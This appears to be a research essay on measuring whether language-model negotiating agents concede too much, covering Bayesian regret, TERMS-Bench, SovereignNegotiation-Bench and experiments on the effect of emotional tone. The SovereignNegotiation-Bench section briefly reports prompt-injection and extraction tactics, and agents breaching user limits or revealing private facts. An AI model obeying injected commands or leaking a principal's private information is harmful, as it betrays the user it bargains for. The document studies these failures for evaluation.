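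However, consistency with the buyer's own figures isn't a sufficient standard. A buyer who thinks only one low-cost seller in ten bluffs will update to 0.81 and be consistent, even in a market where half of low-cost sellers bluff. To detect that error, the evaluator has to set the bluff rate and give the buyer either the rate or enough past sales to estimate it. BASIL also tests only beliefs, but the evaluator needs payoffs and a decision to pay or hold to distinguish deference from credulity.

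Training against the original measure could do harm. When Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent answers, the extra shift for the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the model's response to a third party's opinion rose from roughly zero to 0.66. A buyer trained this way might become less deferential to its owner but easier for a stranger to persuade.

### When anger is evidence

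The second test requires the buyer to ignore tone, but tone can be evidence. A seller who would lose money at a price of 60 may be more likely to get angry at the offer than one who would profit. If 60% of high-cost sellers and 30% of low-cost sellers react angrily, anger has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of high costs, and a buyer would be wrong to ignore it.

People do seem to treat anger this way. In *The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations* (Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead, 2004), students negotiated by computer with an opponent whose offers followed a fixed script. *Emotion in social conflict* (Van Kleef, 2004) reports that the students were selling mobile phones and sometimes saw notes from the buyer, such as "this offer makes me really angry" or "I am happy with this offer". They believed the buyer didn't know they could see these notes. Over six rounds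 they conceded an average of 210 points to an angry buyer, 173 to one who expressed no emotion and 122 to a happy one.

A second experiment also measured beliefs. It varied how quickly the buyer conceded, and the students afterwards estimated the buyer's limit on a scale from 1 to 15, where a higher number meant a tougher limit.

| Buyer's concessions | Estimated limit, angry / happy | Points conceded, angry / happy |
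|---|---|---|
| Small | 8.98 / 7.17 | 240 / 73 |
| Moderate | 8.38 / 8.06 | 219 / 146 |
| Large | 7.50 / 7.38 | 208 / 166 |

Anger clearly affected the estimated limit only when the buyer conceded little. It also affected the students' own concessions most in that case, and had no statistically detectable effect on them when the buyer conceded a lot. This is what we would expect if the students were looking for information about the limit, since generous offers already provide some.

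Students' estimates of the buyer's limit explain only part of anger's effect on their concessions. Among students facing small concessions, the standardized effect was 0.57, and it fell to 0.34 once van Kleef controlled for those estimates. So about 40% of the effect went through beliefs about the limit. The rest could be deference, or a belief that the students weren't asked about, such as a fear that the buyer would walk out. Even the 40% is uncertain, because students who had already conceded a lot may have decided afterwards that the buyer's limit was tight.

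Sinaceur and Tiedens (2006), in *Get mad and get more than even*, found that anger won concessions only from people with poor alternatives. In their face-to-face experiment, anger worked by making the person seem tougher. The dependence on alternatives also fits updating, because people with a good outside option need to be surer that a counterpart's limit is real before conceding makes sense. But someone can seem tough because they are stubborn or because their costs are high, so the private question in the fifth test should cover both.

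Côté, Hideg and van Kleef (2013), in *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations*, compared felt anger with faked anger. In a video experiment, people demanded less of a counterpart who felt angry than of a neutral one, because the angry counterpart seemed tough. They demanded more of a counterpart who faked anger, because they trusted that counterpart less. The offer in the video was the same each time, according to Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Emotion in Negotiations*. Demanding more can reflect a sound inference if bluffers are more likely to fake anger. For example, if 5% of high-cost sellers and 20% of low-cost sellers fake anger, the likelihood ratio is 0.25, and seeing faked anger lowers the probability of high cost from 0.30 to about 0.10.

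None of these experiments shows that people gave anger the right weight. Van Kleef's studies used a script that assigned anger at random, so it was uninformative, but the students could not have known that. The right weight may also differ between groups. *Cultural Variance in the Interpersonal Effects of Anger in Negotiations*, published in *Psychological Science*, found that anger drew larger concessions from European American negotiators and smaller ones from Asian and Asian American negotiators. A third study in that paper traced the difference to norms about whether anger was appropriate.

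An evaluator should therefore test tone only when the buyer knows how it relates to the seller's limit. Otherwise the evaluator can measure a response to tone but can't say whether the response was a mistake. One test is to assign the tone by coin toss and tell the buyer so, which makes any response to tone an error. Another is to make 60% of high-cost sellers and 30% of low-cost sellers angry, give the buyer these rates, and check that the buyer's probability of facing a high-cost seller rises to 0.46 after anger and falls to about 0.20 after calm. A buyer who passes both tests can use tone as evidence when it is informative and disregard it when it isn't. Both tests suit language models, whose tone an experimenter can set directly.

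### Sound reasons to pay without a change of belief

The 62.5% threshold assumes a buyer who cares only about the average gain from this one sale. Other buyers could reasonably pay at a lower probability.

| Buyer | Lowest probability of high cost at which paying 85 is right |
|---|---|
| Original buyer | 62.5% |
| Dislikes risk (values each gain at its square root) | 39% |
| Gets later deals worth 10 from this seller, but only by paying 85 | 37.5% |
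| Buys for an owner who loses 20 if there is no camera today | 42% |

At 46%, every buyer except the original one should pay. An evaluator who didn't know about the owner's deadline would wrongly record an excess concession of 25, so the buyer's instructions should state what a delay costs, how much risk is acceptable and whether the two sides will meet again. Future dealings can also be a reason to hold out, because more sellers will insist when a buyer is known to give in.

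A dislike of risk or an urgent deadline applies equally whether the seller is calm or angry, so neither can explain why the same buyer holds out against a calm seller but pays an angry one. Concern about future dealings is harder to rule out, because an angry seller may refuse to do business again, and a buyer who values the relationship could reasonably pay to prevent that. The simplest way to exclude this motive is to make the sale anonymous and tell the buyer that the two sides will never meet again.

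## Scoring concessions against an ideal Bayesian negotiator

A buyer who pays 85 for the camera when the warranted offer is 60 makes an excess concession of 25, whatever the seller has done so far. But paying 85 is a worse mistake before the seller has refused anything than after one refusal, because each refusal makes it more likely that an offer of 60 would fail. Regret reflects this difference. It is the expected gain from the best available move minus the expected gain from the buyer's actual move, both based only on the evidence the buyer had at the time.

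### Building the ideal observer

To find the best available move, the evaluator computes an ideal observer, which needs a prior (how common each type of seller is) and a rule for how each type behaves. For the camera, the prior is a 30% chance of a high cost, and the rule is the refusal rates used earlier, with low-cost sellers refusing 60 half the time in an early round. The evaluator uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of a high cost after each refusal, and finds the best move by working back from the last round.

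Suppose the buyer can offer 60 in two early rounds and must then either pay 85 or make 60 a final offer. After two refusals the buyer should pay, for a gain of 15. Now go back one round. After one refusal there is a 54% chance that the seller has low costs, so another early offer succeeds with probability 0.269. Making it is worth

0.269 × 40 + 0.731 × 15 = 21.7,

slightly more than the 21.5 from a final offer. The same calculation one round earlier shows that the whole negotiation is worth 28.1 to an ideal buyer.

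In general, if b is the buyer's belief before round k, the value of reaching that round is

V_k(b) = max over a of { g(a, b) + Σ_o P(o | a, b) × V_{k+1}(b_o) },

where a is a possible move, g(a, b) is the expected gain from a deal made in this round, o is any reply that keeps the talks going, and b_o is the updated belief after that reply. Programmers call this method dynamic programming.

The table gives the regret of a buyer who has no early rounds left.

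| Refusals so far | Regret from paying 85 | Regret from a final offer of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 6.0 |

Paying after one refusal has a regret of about 6.5. Paying after two refusals is warranted and has zero regret. Holding out after two refusals is a mistake, but its regret is only 0.3, so an evaluator who just counted wrong moves would score it the same as paying 85 at the outset. If another early round were still available after two refusals, though, paying would have a regret of 4.6, the value of one more try.

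Regret is the expected loss from a decision, which can differ from how the decision turns out. Compared with making a final offer, a buyer who pays after one refusal ends up 15 better off if the seller's cost is 80 and 25 worse off if it is 40. Weighting these two results by their probabilities gives the regret of 6.5. An evaluator with an ideal observer can calculate this average loss from a single decision, while one who looked only at outcomes would need about 100 sales to estimate it to within 4 either way, because individual results vary so much.

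### TERMS-Bench and its counterpart

Zhang and colleagues built an observer of this kind for language models in TERMS-Bench, a test they released in May 2026. In most earlier tests, one model bargained with another, so a poor price could reflect either the tested model's mistakes or its opponent's skill. TERMS-Bench replaces the opposing model with a program whose rules the evaluator knows but the tested model doesn't.

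The model plays a buyer or a seller and bargains over a single price, normally between 0 and 100, for up to ten rounds. The program gives the counterpart three hidden traits: a reservation value, an urgency between 0 and 1, and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. Neither side gains anything without a deal. In a third of the negotiations, no price is acceptable to both sides, so the model should leave without a deal. In another third, the counterpart tends to be more urgent than usual.

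When the counterpart is a seller, its next price is

next price = last price − λ × (last price − reservation value) + noise.

The price can't rise, and it can't fall below the reservation value. The concession rate λ, which always stays between 0 and 1, is

λ = 0.12 + 0.28 × urgency − c × (buyer's recent concessions) + s.

Here s is 0.10 for a conciliatory seller, 0 for a neutral one and −0.10 for an aggressive one. The term for the buyer's recent concessions is their average size as a fraction of the price range, and c sets how strongly the seller reacts to them.

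Suppose a seller has a reservation value of 40, an urgency of 0.5 and a last price of 80. If the seller is neutral and the buyer has not changed the offer, λ is 0.26 and the next price is 69.6, ignoring noise. An aggressive seller facing the same buyer would ask 73.6. If the buyer had been raising the offer by 5 a round and c were 1.8, the aggressive seller would ask 77.2. A buyer who concedes quickly to an aggressive seller therefore gets smaller price cuts in return.

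A seller never accepts less than its reservation value. Above that value, it is more likely to accept a higher offer, an offer made later in the talks, or any offer if its urgency is high. It also responds to the buyer's recent moves, and holding firm works better against a conciliatory seller than against an aggressive one. Under the published settings, a neutral seller with a reservation value of 40 and an urgency of 0.5 accepts a steady offer of 60 about 58% of the time in round 1 and 83% of the time in round 9, at least in the families that react least to the buyer. A seller with a reservation value above 60 never accepts it. Between these two sellers, a refusal favors the one with the higher reservation value by a likelihood ratio of 2.4 in round 1 and 5.9 in round 9, so insistence late in the talks is stronger evidence of a real limit.

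From round 5, the seller may also walk out, but only if the buyer's latest offer is below the seller's reservation value. A walkout therefore proves that the limit was real, but by then the buyer can't use the information. The opening price reveals much less because the program varies it at random. A neutral seller with a limit of 40 and an urgency of 0.5 may start anywhere between about 50 and 81.

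The program first fixes the counterpart's move and price. It then picks a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and a posture (conceding, holding or pressing), and GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, turns these into a message of one to three sentences. The message can sound angry, but GPT-5.2's instructions forbid it from changing the price or adding deadlines, constraints or factual claims, such as a claim to have an offer of 80 from a dealer.

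A counterpart's tone can be evidence of its stance. Where messages are informative, an aggressive counterpart's message is negative 75% of the time, a neutral one's 25% and a conciliatory one's 2%. If all three stances are equally likely initially, one negative message raises the probability of an aggressive stance from 33% to 73%. The program chooses stance and reservation value independently, so tone isn't direct evidence of the reservation value. It can still help estimate that value indirectly, for example by suggesting that a high opening price comes from an aggressive stance rather than a high cost.

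Zhang and colleagues created six families of counterpart from these rules, and the model isn't told which one it faces.

| Family | How it bargains | Its messages |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Mostly according to its hidden traits | Informative about stance |
| Taciturn | Same rules as Candid | Always neutral |
| Expressive | Reacts strongly to the model's recent moves | Informative about stance |
| Strategic | Same rules as Expressive | Always neutral |
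| Stochastic | Reacts moderately, with very noisy prices | Weakly informative |
| Adversarial | Reacts most strongly and is aggressive 80% of the time | Always negative and pressing |

The ideal observer, which Zhang and colleagues call the oracle, knows all these rules. It assigns a probability to each combination of reservation value, urgency and stance, updates these probabilities after every move, and chooses its own moves by working backward from round 10.

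### What the models earned

Zhang and colleagues ran 13 models through the same 1,800 negotiations. For comparison, they added three simple programs that ignore messages and concede 1%, 10% or 30% of the remaining distance to their own limit with each offer. The main score is the share of the zone of possible agreement that a negotiator captured when a deal was possible, counting a failed deal as zero.

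| Negotiator | Possible deals closed | Share of the zone captured | Percentage of the oracle's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.694 | 76% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.686 | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 0.660 | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.606 | 67% |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 0.601 | 66% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.522 | 57% |
| Program conceding 30% | 99.9% | 0.387 | 43% |
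| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.189 | 22% |

The stronger models closed deals at nearly the same rate. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed nearly every possible deal but kept only about half of what was available. GPT-4o-mini, by far the oldest model tested, did worse than all three simple programs. The developers of the leading models have since released successors, so these scores from early 2026 may not describe the agents now in use.

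Even the people who designed a test can misread its transcripts. In one example, GPT-5.4, playing the seller, thanks the buyer for "staying engaged" while coming down from 55 to 29.7, the buyer's limit. Zhang and colleagues say the seller captured almost none of the zone. But they give the seller's own limit as 17.8, so if the roles are labelled correctly, it captured all of it.

Zhang and colleagues also converted the scores into money by placing models in a simulated small business that buys goods for resale. Over 192 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592, the best simple program $48,776 and GPT-4o-mini $19,786. These totals fell short of the best feasible profit by 29%, 50% and 80%. They call this shortfall regret, but the benchmark is a business that already knew each supplier's limit. That is a stricter standard than the one used for regret in the camera example, and even an ideal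 Bayesian buyer would fall short of it.

### Splitting the gap to the oracle

A model can fall short of the oracle because it draws the wrong conclusions from the evidence, because the evidence leaves the counterpart's type uncertain, or because it acts badly on what it knows. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues ran some models under two further conditions. In one, the model received a summary of the exact Bayesian posterior in every round. In the other, it received the counterpart's actual reservation value, urgency and stance. If U is the average gain under each condition, then

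U(oracle) − U(base) = [U(posterior) − U(base)] + [U(revealed) − U(posterior)] + [U(oracle) − U(revealed)].

The three brackets measure inference, uncertainty and control, in that order. Suppose a camera buyer offers 60 once and pays 85 if the seller refuses, earning 23.75 on average. If the buyer knew that the probability of a high cost after a refusal is 0.46, they would switch to a final offer of 60 and earn 28. If they knew the seller's actual cost, they would earn 32.5. Inference is then worth 28 − 23.75 = 4.25, and uncertainty 32.5 − 28 = 4.5. Only a buyer who knew the seller's cost could have earned that 4.5, so missing it isn't a mistake.

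For four models, the gap divides as follows. The shares add up to 100%, so any that the paper doesn't state can be calculated by subtraction.

| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | about 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

For Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20, most of the gap came from not knowing the counterpart's type. GPT-4o-mini did little better even when it had that information, so most of its gap had another cause.

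Opus 4.7's negative control share means that it earned more than the oracle once it knew the counterpart's type. Zhang and colleagues attribute such results to approximations in the oracle's calculations. A simpler additional reason is that the oracle, as they formally define it, has to infer the type, so a model that already knows it has an advantage. In the camera market, that advantage would make control −4.5.

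For some of its results, the paper instead describes the oracle as having full information. By that standard, an ideal Bayesian camera buyer would score only 86% despite making no mistakes. The percentages of the oracle's gain in the earlier table therefore don't measure excess concession.

Giving the models the exact posterior helped surprisingly little. It closed 1% of the gap for Opus 4.7 and 18% for Opus 4.6, and made GPT-4o-mini slightly worse. One possible reason is that a seller's likely limit isn't very useful without a way to predict how the seller will respond to an offer.

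For every frontier model, the error in its stated beliefs stayed flat or rose over the ten rounds of negotiation. Selection may explain part of this trend, because easy negotiations end early and leave the harder ones in the later rounds. Stance was the hardest trait to infer, and the models for which Zhang and colleagues report accuracy identified it correctly only 39 to 46% of the time.

In a further experiment, GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini received more and more information about the counterpart. These are the shares of the zone they captured without seeing any messages.

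| Information supplied | GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.558 | 0.201 |
| The counterpart's rules | 0.610 | 0.165 |
| Rules, family, urgency and stance | 0.636 | 0.145 |
| All of these and the reservation value | 0.967 | 0.182 |

GPT-5 could exploit a known limit, but GPT-4o-mini couldn't. Zhang and colleagues conclude that about 80% of GPT-5's possible improvement depends on acting well under uncertainty. That probably overstates the room for improvement, since even an ideal negotiator would capture less without knowing the limit.

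Zhang and colleagues recovered some of the loss by using an automatic search to improve GPT-5's prompt. Its score on new negotiations, which also gives credit for leaving when no deal is possible, rose from 0.674 to 0.776, closing 38% of the gap to an oracle with full information. The new prompt was mostly ordinary bargaining advice, such as opening ambitiously and conceding in small steps. Since the prompt contained no new information about the counterpart, at least part of GPT-5's original shortfall came from its bargaining strategy.

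### What the messages cost

Informative messages can't hurt an ideal negotiator in TERMS-Bench, because it can ignore them. Yet all 13 models captured less of the zone against the Candid and Expressive families, whose messages are informative, than against the Taciturn and Strategic families, which follow the same economic rules but always sound neutral. Zhang and colleagues report losses of 0.009 to 0.063 of the zone, although their appendix lists 0.072 for GPT-5.5. They conclude that warm messages lead models to concede too much and that pressure makes their play brittle.

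The published results give a reason for caution. Averaged in the same way, they show that the simple programs conceding 10% and 1% also captured less against the families with informative messages, by 0.039 and 0.033 respectively. The median loss among the models was 0.044. The simple programs ignore messages, so language can't explain their losses. A likelier explanation is that urgency, stance and opening prices were drawn separately for each family, and the families with informative messages happened to get harder negotiations. All 13 models faced the same draws, so their 13 losses are weaker evidence than 13 independent results would be.

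Switching off the messages gives a more direct test because the counterpart's economic rules stay the same within each family. Zhang and colleagues did this with three models.

| Model | Share captured with messages | Share captured without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.670 | 0.706 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.588 | 0.630 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.188 | 0.216 |

Only Grok 4.20's overall gain was statistically clear. Among completed deals, both Grok and Opus 4.6 clearly did better without messages, by 0.040, or about one point on the price in a zone 25 points wide. GPT-5 also did better without messages in the information experiment, except when it already knew the reservation value. GPT-4o-mini did worse without messages in that experiment, so its results are mixed.

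These losses seem to come more from deference than from believing the counterpart too readily. The messages made no factual claims, and removing the messages changed the average error in the models' stated beliefs by less than 0.011. The average could still miss some shifts, such as a belief that moved too high in one negotiation and too low in another.

Opus 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse without messages against the Strategic family, which fits this account less well. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that models can use language when it is their only source of information. But this family's messages are always neutral, and the test without messages included only about 40 negotiations per family, so chance is at least as good an explanation.

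Most models did worst against the Adversarial family, but that doesn't show that hostile language was responsible, because this family is also more often aggressive and reacts more strongly to concessions.

The losses from informative messages shrank when Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on 11 models, using price histories for 831 Amazon products. Opus 4.6's loss fell from 0.063 to 0.021, and three models no longer had a loss. The ranking of the models stayed much the same. Zhang and colleagues suggest that knowing a product's usual price made the models less sensitive to how the counterpart talked.

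### Accurate beliefs and poor bargains

A model can understand its counterpart and still bargain badly. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery, warranty and colour. Each side had its own priorities, so both could gain if each gave way on what mattered less to it. In some trials, one or both sides received a ranked summary of the other's preferences. The main experiments used Qwen3-235B, an open model whose reasoning the researchers could read, with 100 trials per condition.

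A seller who knows that the buyer badly wants quick delivery should offer it in return for a higher price. But when only the seller had this kind of information, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither side had it. When both sides were informed, their combined score rose only from 1.096 to 1.148, on a scale where each side's ideal outcome counts as 1.

The sellers' reasoning showed that they had usually identified the buyer's priorities early and correctly. To see what they did with this knowledge, Cosentino and colleagues used two measures for each new offer:

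c = Σ_f max(0, d_f × Δ_f)

g = (1/K) × Σ_k sign(θ_k) × Δ_k.

The first score, c, measures how far the offer moved towards what the negotiator believes the other side wants. For each term f that the negotiator mentions, d_f is the direction it thinks the other side prefers, and Δ_f is the change in the negotiator's offer on that term. The second score, g, measures whether the offer also improved on the negotiator's own K highest priorities, where θ_k is the weight of priority k. A seller who speeds up delivery and raises the price scores well on both, while one who only speeds up delivery scores well on c alone.

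The models often gave the other side what it wanted without getting enough in return. Final agreements depended much more on the first price either side mentioned than on what the two sides valued. When a prompt required the model to name something to give and something to ask for before each offer, its individual moves looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient.

These sellers' beliefs were largely accurate, so they weren't credulous. They may have been deferring to the buyer or planning badly, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Both sides were language models whose strategies could change with the information, so the experiment also has no ideal observer and can't show how much of any concession was excessive.

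A model that states its beliefs as probabilities is easier to check. Cui and Lin (2026), in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, trained a small model (8 billion parameters) to do this using conversations in which two campers divide packages of food, water and firewood. Each camper ranks the three items privately, so there are six possible rankings. A "teacher" system used a language model to score how well the conversation fitted each ranking, and updated its probabilities from those scores. The small model, the "student", then learned to write out the six probabilities along with its next move.

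Cui and Lin measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth. Lower is better, and assigning equal probability to all six rankings gives a score of 0.139. Over 1,054 turns in new conversations, the teacher scored 0.085 and the student 0.114. A prompted model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.194, worse than assigning equal probabilities. This model didn't output probabilities, so Cui and Lin estimated them coarsely from five sampled answers per turn.

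The student was still overconfident. On average it gave its favourite ranking a probability of 0.725, but that ranking was correct only 52% of the time. The teacher's method may have contributed. As Cui and Lin describe it, the teacher rescored the entire conversation every turn and combined the result with its previous probabilities, so an early remark could count several times. However, scoring each remark separately did even worse.

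On 181 turns that called for a decision, Cui and Lin compared the student's move with the one a simple planning rule would choose using the student's own probabilities.

| Student's favourite ranking | Move matched the rule | Move didn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 49 | 67 |
| Wrong | 27 | 38 |

The student followed the rule about 42% of the time whether its favourite ranking was right or wrong. Some departures weren't mistakes, because the rule gave the other camper's points as much weight as the student's own, and a self-interested negotiator would often choose differently. But Cui and Lin found that the stated probabilities had only limited influence on the student's actions, so an evaluator who reads "46% likely to have a high cost" in a model's output can't assume the figure determined its offer.

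### How far to trust the ideal

The best move depends on how the simulated counterpart behaves. If low-cost sellers refused early offers 90% of the time instead of 50%, two refusals would raise the probability that the seller's cost is high only to 0.35. Paying 85 would then have a regret of about 11.2 instead of zero. Zhang and colleagues based their counterpart's behaviour on bargaining research but didn't fit it to data from real negotiators. A model with low regret in TERMS-Bench might therefore do poorly against people or other AI agents.

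The oracle also has information that the tested models lack: the counterpart's rules, how common each type is, and the labels for sentiment and posture, which a model has to infer from the text. Some of the gap therefore reflects missing information rather than poor judgement, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as an upper bound. The calculations are also approximate. The appendix puts the oracle's possible reservation values 50 apart, which would be very coarse on a scale from 0 to 100, although the number of types mentioned there implies a finer grid.

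The designer also chooses the prior. A camera buyer who reasonably starts at 50% instead of 30% will reach 67% after one refusal and pay 85. That payment has a regret of 6.5 under the original prior but is correct under the buyer's own. So the evaluator has to make the prior known to the buyer, as with the bluff rate.

A single ideal may not exist when the counterpart also chooses its strategy. Many bargaining games have several equilibria, and a concession that is right in one can be wrong in another. Even within one equilibrium, different moves can be equally good. In Abreu and Gul's war of attrition, a flexible buyer does as well by giving in on day 1 as on day 10, so both choices have zero regret.

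TERMS-Bench avoids this problem by fixing the counterpart's rules, but a strategy that is ideal against fixed rules can be easy to exploit once the other side adapts. Offering 60 twice and then paying 85 is worth 28.1 to the camera buyer, but only 15 once low-cost sellers learn to refuse twice. A single final offer of 60 is worth 28 in both cases, as long as sellers believe it is final.

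## Experiments that change the tone and keep the economics fixed

A fixed counterpart also lets an evaluator isolate the effect of tone. For example, a scripted camera seller asks 85, refuses 60 twice and then accepts it. The evaluator writes calm, angry and urgent versions of each message, with the same prices and facts, and has the buyer negotiate once with each version. Because the seller's cost, offers and acceptances never change, the wording must be the reason if the buyer pays the angry seller more on average.

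Using every wording in every situation also makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose a buyer pays 85 in 30 of 100 situations when the seller is calm, and in 42 of the same 100 when the seller is angry. Suppose also that only the angry seller gets 85 in 15 of those situations, and only the calm seller does in 3. If tone made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. If each tone were tested on a separate set of 100 situations, a gap at least as large as the one between 30 and 42 would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

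A seller's script can be a fixed list of offers or, as in *TERMS-Bench*, a fixed rule for answering the buyer. Rules make the talks more realistic, but the angry and calm sellers' offers stop matching once the buyer reacts to the tone. If an angry message makes the buyer raise an offer in round 2, a seller who responds to concessions may ask for more in round 3 than the calm seller does. The wording still caused the whole difference in results, but some of it came through the seller's reply to the concession. The evaluator can measure the direct effect alone by comparing the buyer's first replies.

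### False urgency and real stonewalling

*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (Liu, 2026) applied this design to 17 open-weight (publicly downloadable) language models, each bargaining for a user. The benchmark has 252 situations, including refunds, rent renewals, medical bills and sales of used goods. In one, an agent negotiates Ethan's hospital bill of $5,450. The agent may agree to pay up to $2,650 without checking, must ask Ethan about any amount between $2,650 and $3,600, and may never go higher. It also knows about an inheritance that Ethan has told it not to mention.

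Liu's main measure is faithful success, which requires the agent to handle the negotiation properly without breaching a duty to the user. An agent breaches a duty if it accepts terms beyond the user's limit, agrees when it should have asked first, or reveals the limit or private facts.

Each situation comes in seven versions, a control with a cooperative counterparty and one for each of six tactics. Lowballing and stonewalling change the counterparty's offers. False urgency, false authority, injection and extraction (a pretext for requesting private information) change only the messages and keep the control's concession schedule. The table gives averages over the 17 models, with changes in percentage points.

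| Tactic | What differs from the control | Faithful success | Change in success | Change in breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | | 38% | | |
| False urgency | Messages | 37% | 0 | +1 |
| False authority | Messages | 38% | +1 | 0 |
| Extraction | Messages | 35% | −3 | +4 |
| Injection | Messages | 25% | −12 | +16 |
| Lowballing | Offers | 30% | −7 | +6 |
| Stonewalling | Offers | 29% | −9 | +3 |

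Prompt injection hides a command to the AI agent in the counterparty's message, so its large effect reflects a security failure rather than a response to bargaining pressure.

False urgency and false authority had no statistically detectable effect on success rates. Four of the models succeeded less than 10% of the time even with the cooperative counterparty, so pressure could hardly make them worse. But the five models that did best with that counterparty had room to do worse, and their average success rate barely changed. It was 69.8% with the cooperative counterparty, 69.4% under false urgency and 71.0% under false authority.

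Stonewalling did more damage. Success fell by 9 points, and Qwen3.5-27B's success rate fell from 59% to 23%. Breaches rose by only 3 points, so most of the additional failures were probably missed deals rather than bad ones. When an institution stonewalled, the agents escalated in only 56% of cases, although they always could. A simple rule-based agent that Liu wrote for comparison escalated every time.

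The results for urgency and authority reflect more than tone, because saying that an offer expires tonight makes a claim as well as sounding urgent. The results also cover only open models with at most 120 billion parameters. An agent that ignored every message would pass this test too, so a full test must also vary how credible the claims are.

Breach rates don't measure the size of concessions either. Suppose Ethan's agent would normally hold out for $2,000 but settles for $2,600 because the hospital says the offer is about to expire. Ethan pays $600 more, and the agent has breached no duty. Some of the final offers in the benchmark are bluffs, so whether accepting a final offer is an excess concession depends on how often such offers are real and on what the agent could know about that.

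Liu reports surplus, a measure of how good the deal was for the user, where zero is a deal exactly at the user's limit. The models' averages ranged from −0.34 to 0.32, compared with 0.70 for the rule-based agent. But Liu gives these figures by model and not by tactic, so we can't tell from them whether urgency made agents concede more within their limits.

Another of Liu's experiments shows that the comparison is feasible. For two models, Liu edited the agent's first message to include a sentence stating the user's limit, and only the counterparty saw the edited version. Among pairs in which both versions ended in a deal and the agent had not revealed the limit itself, the sentence lowered surplus by 0.30 for one model and 0.32 for the other. The same calculation for each tactic would show how much urgency lowers the user's surplus.

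Asking people to judge the concessions may not work as well. In an earlier version of the benchmark, three annotators labelled 300 items. They largely agreed on whether an agent had leaked private information (Fleiss' kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), but agreed much less on whether it had conceded too much (kappa of 0.21).

### Angry buyers who also bargained differently

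In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) found much larger effects. They instructed a buyer and a seller, both run by the same language model, to be neutral, angry, fearful, sad, surprised or happy. Five models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.5, negotiated over 350 products in all 36 combinations of emotions. Averaging over the other side's emotion gives six conditions for buyers and six for sellers. These are the results for buyers.

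| Buyer's emotion | Ended in a deal | Ended in rejection | Average discount in completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.4% | 87% | 0.0% |
| Fearful | 3.5% | 55% | 17.4% |
| Sad | 6.4% | 59% | 10.0% |
| Surprised | 13.1% | 56% | 8.0% |
| Neutral | 15.3% | 57% | 8.6% |
| Happy | 28.9% | 30% | 10.1% |

The rest reached the round limit. In half of the negotiations, the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so no acceptable deal existed. The deal rates in the other half must therefore have been roughly twice those in the table.

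Sellers cut their prices each round by an average of 12.7% of the retail price when the buyer was angry and 4.5% when the buyer was happy. Across the twelve conditions, those with faster concessions tended to have fewer deals (a correlation of −0.52).

Both sides were live models, so the buyers' offers could change along with their tone, and the results can't show whether anger itself wins concessions or puts deals at risk. The prompt for angry agents included "respond firmly" and "resist aggressive discount requests", which are instructions about how to bargain. Luca and colleagues also tried prompts that named only the emotion, and deal rates hardly changed. But these prompts didn't hold the offers fixed either, and angry buyers still turned down almost every deal. A seller who conceded to an angry buyer may have been reacting to the tone, to a low offer or to the prospect of losing the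 sale. In van Kleef's experiments with people, by contrast, the angry opponent's offers followed a script.

Tone was also a poor guide to firmness. Angry sellers cut their prices nearly twice as fast as neutral ones, by 11.8% a round compared with 6.2%, even though they were prompted to be firm.

The measure of concessions has problems too. It divides the total price cut by the number of rounds, which makes concessions in short negotiations look steeper. Negotiations averaged 6.1 turns with angry buyers and 13.6 with happy buyers, so the same total cut would look about 2.2 times as steep with an angry buyer. The reported concessions were 2.8 times as steep. The products also ranged in price from six dollars to $12.5 million. The published percentages seem to come from dividing average dollar concessions by a single average price of about $1.5 million, in which case a few houses affect the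 result more than hundreds of household goods.

The correlation is weak evidence. If the twelve points were independent, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about 8% of the time, but they aren't independent, because each negotiation counts once for its buyer and once for its seller.

### The same bargain in another language or persona

Wording can change a negotiation even when it has nothing to do with either side's limit. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, Eom and Khandwekar (2026) had Gemini 3.6 Flash play both sides of 12 sales in English and Korean, with the same goods and private targets. The two sides agreed 52.5% of the time in English and 77.3% of the time in Korean. Buyers opened with almost identical offers in both languages, but sellers' concessions were then larger in Korean, by 35% of the distance between the two sides' targets.

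The effect of language depended on the buyer's instructions. Buyers told to be cooperative reached a deal 98.6% of the time in both languages. Buyers with no persona reached one 25.0% of the time in English and 73.6% in Korean. In a repeat with Qwen3.7 Flash, agreement was again higher in Korean, but by only 13.9 percentage points, and the lower bound of the confidence interval was zero.

Eom and Khandwekar can't say which side caused the difference, because buyer and seller always shared a language. They also translated the instructions, and "headstrong" may sound weaker in Korean. Prices in completed deals favoured Korean-speaking buyers, but buyers and sellers didn't complete the same deals in both languages, and only two of the 12 sales produced at least one deal in every condition.

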